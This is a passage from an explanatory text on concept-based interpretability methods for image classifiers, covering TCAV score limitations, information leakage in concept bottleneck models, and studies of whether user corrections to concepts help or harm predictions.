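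Dividing by $\tau_i$ also means that the score reflects how certain the direction of an influence is, not how strong it is. A tiny effect counts as almost 1 if the CAV is precise enough. So α-TCAV, like the original TCAV, doesn't show which concept has the strongest influence.

Smoothing can't correct a CAV that represents the wrong thing, either. If most of the striped birds in a probe dataset are sparrows, the CAV for "striped" may partly represent "sparrow". Schnoor and colleagues checked for this in bird photographs by computing a second CAV from comparisons within each species. The share of positive derivatives sometimes differed considerably between the two CAVs. Smoothing hardly changed how concepts ranked, so a user who looks only at their order would see nearly the same explanation with or without it.

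### Concept values that carry extra information

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) seems to avoid these problems, but leakage can make its concept values misleading too.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms of leakage. Let $C_i$ be the true value of a concept, $\hat C_i$ the model's internal value for it, and $Y$ the label. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Task leakage occurs when

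$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y),$$

so that the model's value reveals more about the label than the true concept does. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the value for one concept reveals more about a second concept than the true value would.

Suppose all birds of two equally common species, A and B, have striped chests. The true concept then says nothing about the species. A model could still learn to output 0.95 for "striped chest" when it sees species A and 0.75 when it sees species B, and compute

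$$s=10\,(\text{striped chest}-0.85),$$

with label A if $s$ is above zero and B otherwise. It gets every bird right. The user sees "striped chest: detected" for both species and can't tell why the labels differ. If the user confirms the stripes on a bird of species B by setting the value to 1, $s$ rises from −1 to 1.5 and the correct label becomes wrong, although the user made no mistake.

A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that the concepts explain the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four types of CBM on a measure of task leakage. An ordinary CBM scored 0.052, and a variant called ECBM scored 0.002. The ECBM scored lower because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept list doesn't show users how it chose the label.

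### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage makes concept bottleneck models impractical, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. For example, if nobody labelled scales, a model that has to tell reptiles from other animals must get that information some other way or be inaccurate.

The main experiment used only 22 of the 112 bird attributes. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) with very little leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a hybrid model with 500 extra, unnamed activations identified 73.3%. The hybrid recognised the 22 concepts about as well as the CBM did, and correcting them still improved its labels. To make corrections useful, Espinosa Zarlenga trained the hybrid to predict the right label after a program had set all the concepts to their true values.

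The hybrid model also seemed to use the concepts similarly to the model with little leakage. For each species, an average of 4.3 of their five largest weights matched, compared with 4.5 for two versions of the low-leakage model trained from different random starting points. This is good evidence that leakage needn't distort the largest weights, but 500 small weights could together matter more than the top five.

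Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that users can't fully reconstruct the reasoning of a leaky model, but argues that the same is true of any CBM with an incomplete concept list. That doesn't hold for a model that computes its label only from yes-or-no values the user can see. The user can in principle work out the label exactly, however incomplete the list is. The missing concepts make the model less accurate but no harder to predict. A user who wants the right species is probably better off with the hybrid model, while one who wants to predict the model's output may do better with the less accurate one.

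The defence also depends on corrections being safe. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga himself, proved that his proposed conditions for harmless leakage don't guarantee this. They then trained hybrid models on 80 different lists of 50 bird attributes and had a program correct the concepts one by one, in 512 random orders. With the training Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, correcting all 50 reduced the average prediction error slightly, but in 91.2% of the sequences the error at some point rose above its level before any correction.

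The 91% figure includes every sequence in which the average error rose at any point, and the largest rise in a sequence was usually small. It doesn't mean that 91% of corrections produce a wrong label. The result still matters because people rarely correct a whole list. In the sparrow experiment by Bogani and colleagues, they clicked about once per bird. When Verghese and colleagues also penalised harmful steps during training, the share of sequences with a rise in error fell to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%.

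### What a user could notice

A non-expert can see that "plaything" and "road" are strange reasons to label a picture "hockey arena". But a strange explanation can also correctly describe a strange classifier, as with the jerseys that influenced the label "basketball". A non-expert can't tell from the explanation alone whether it is wrong or the classifier is strange. The version with the ice rink would probably raise no suspicion even if the classifier ignored ice.

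A user can't tell from a single TCAV score that another run would give a different one. Showing scores from separate runs would reveal the instability, but not that the CAV for "striped" partly represents sparrows. A class-level explanation also doesn't show which concepts the classifier often fails to detect. A CBM does show this for each picture, because a user who sees the bathtub can also see that its box is grey.

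Leakage may leave a visible sign, such as two birds with identical boxes but different labels, or a label that becomes wrong when the user confirms a true concept. A user has to compare several pictures to notice the first sign, which may instead occur because the boxes hide the exact concept values, as in the sparrow experiment.
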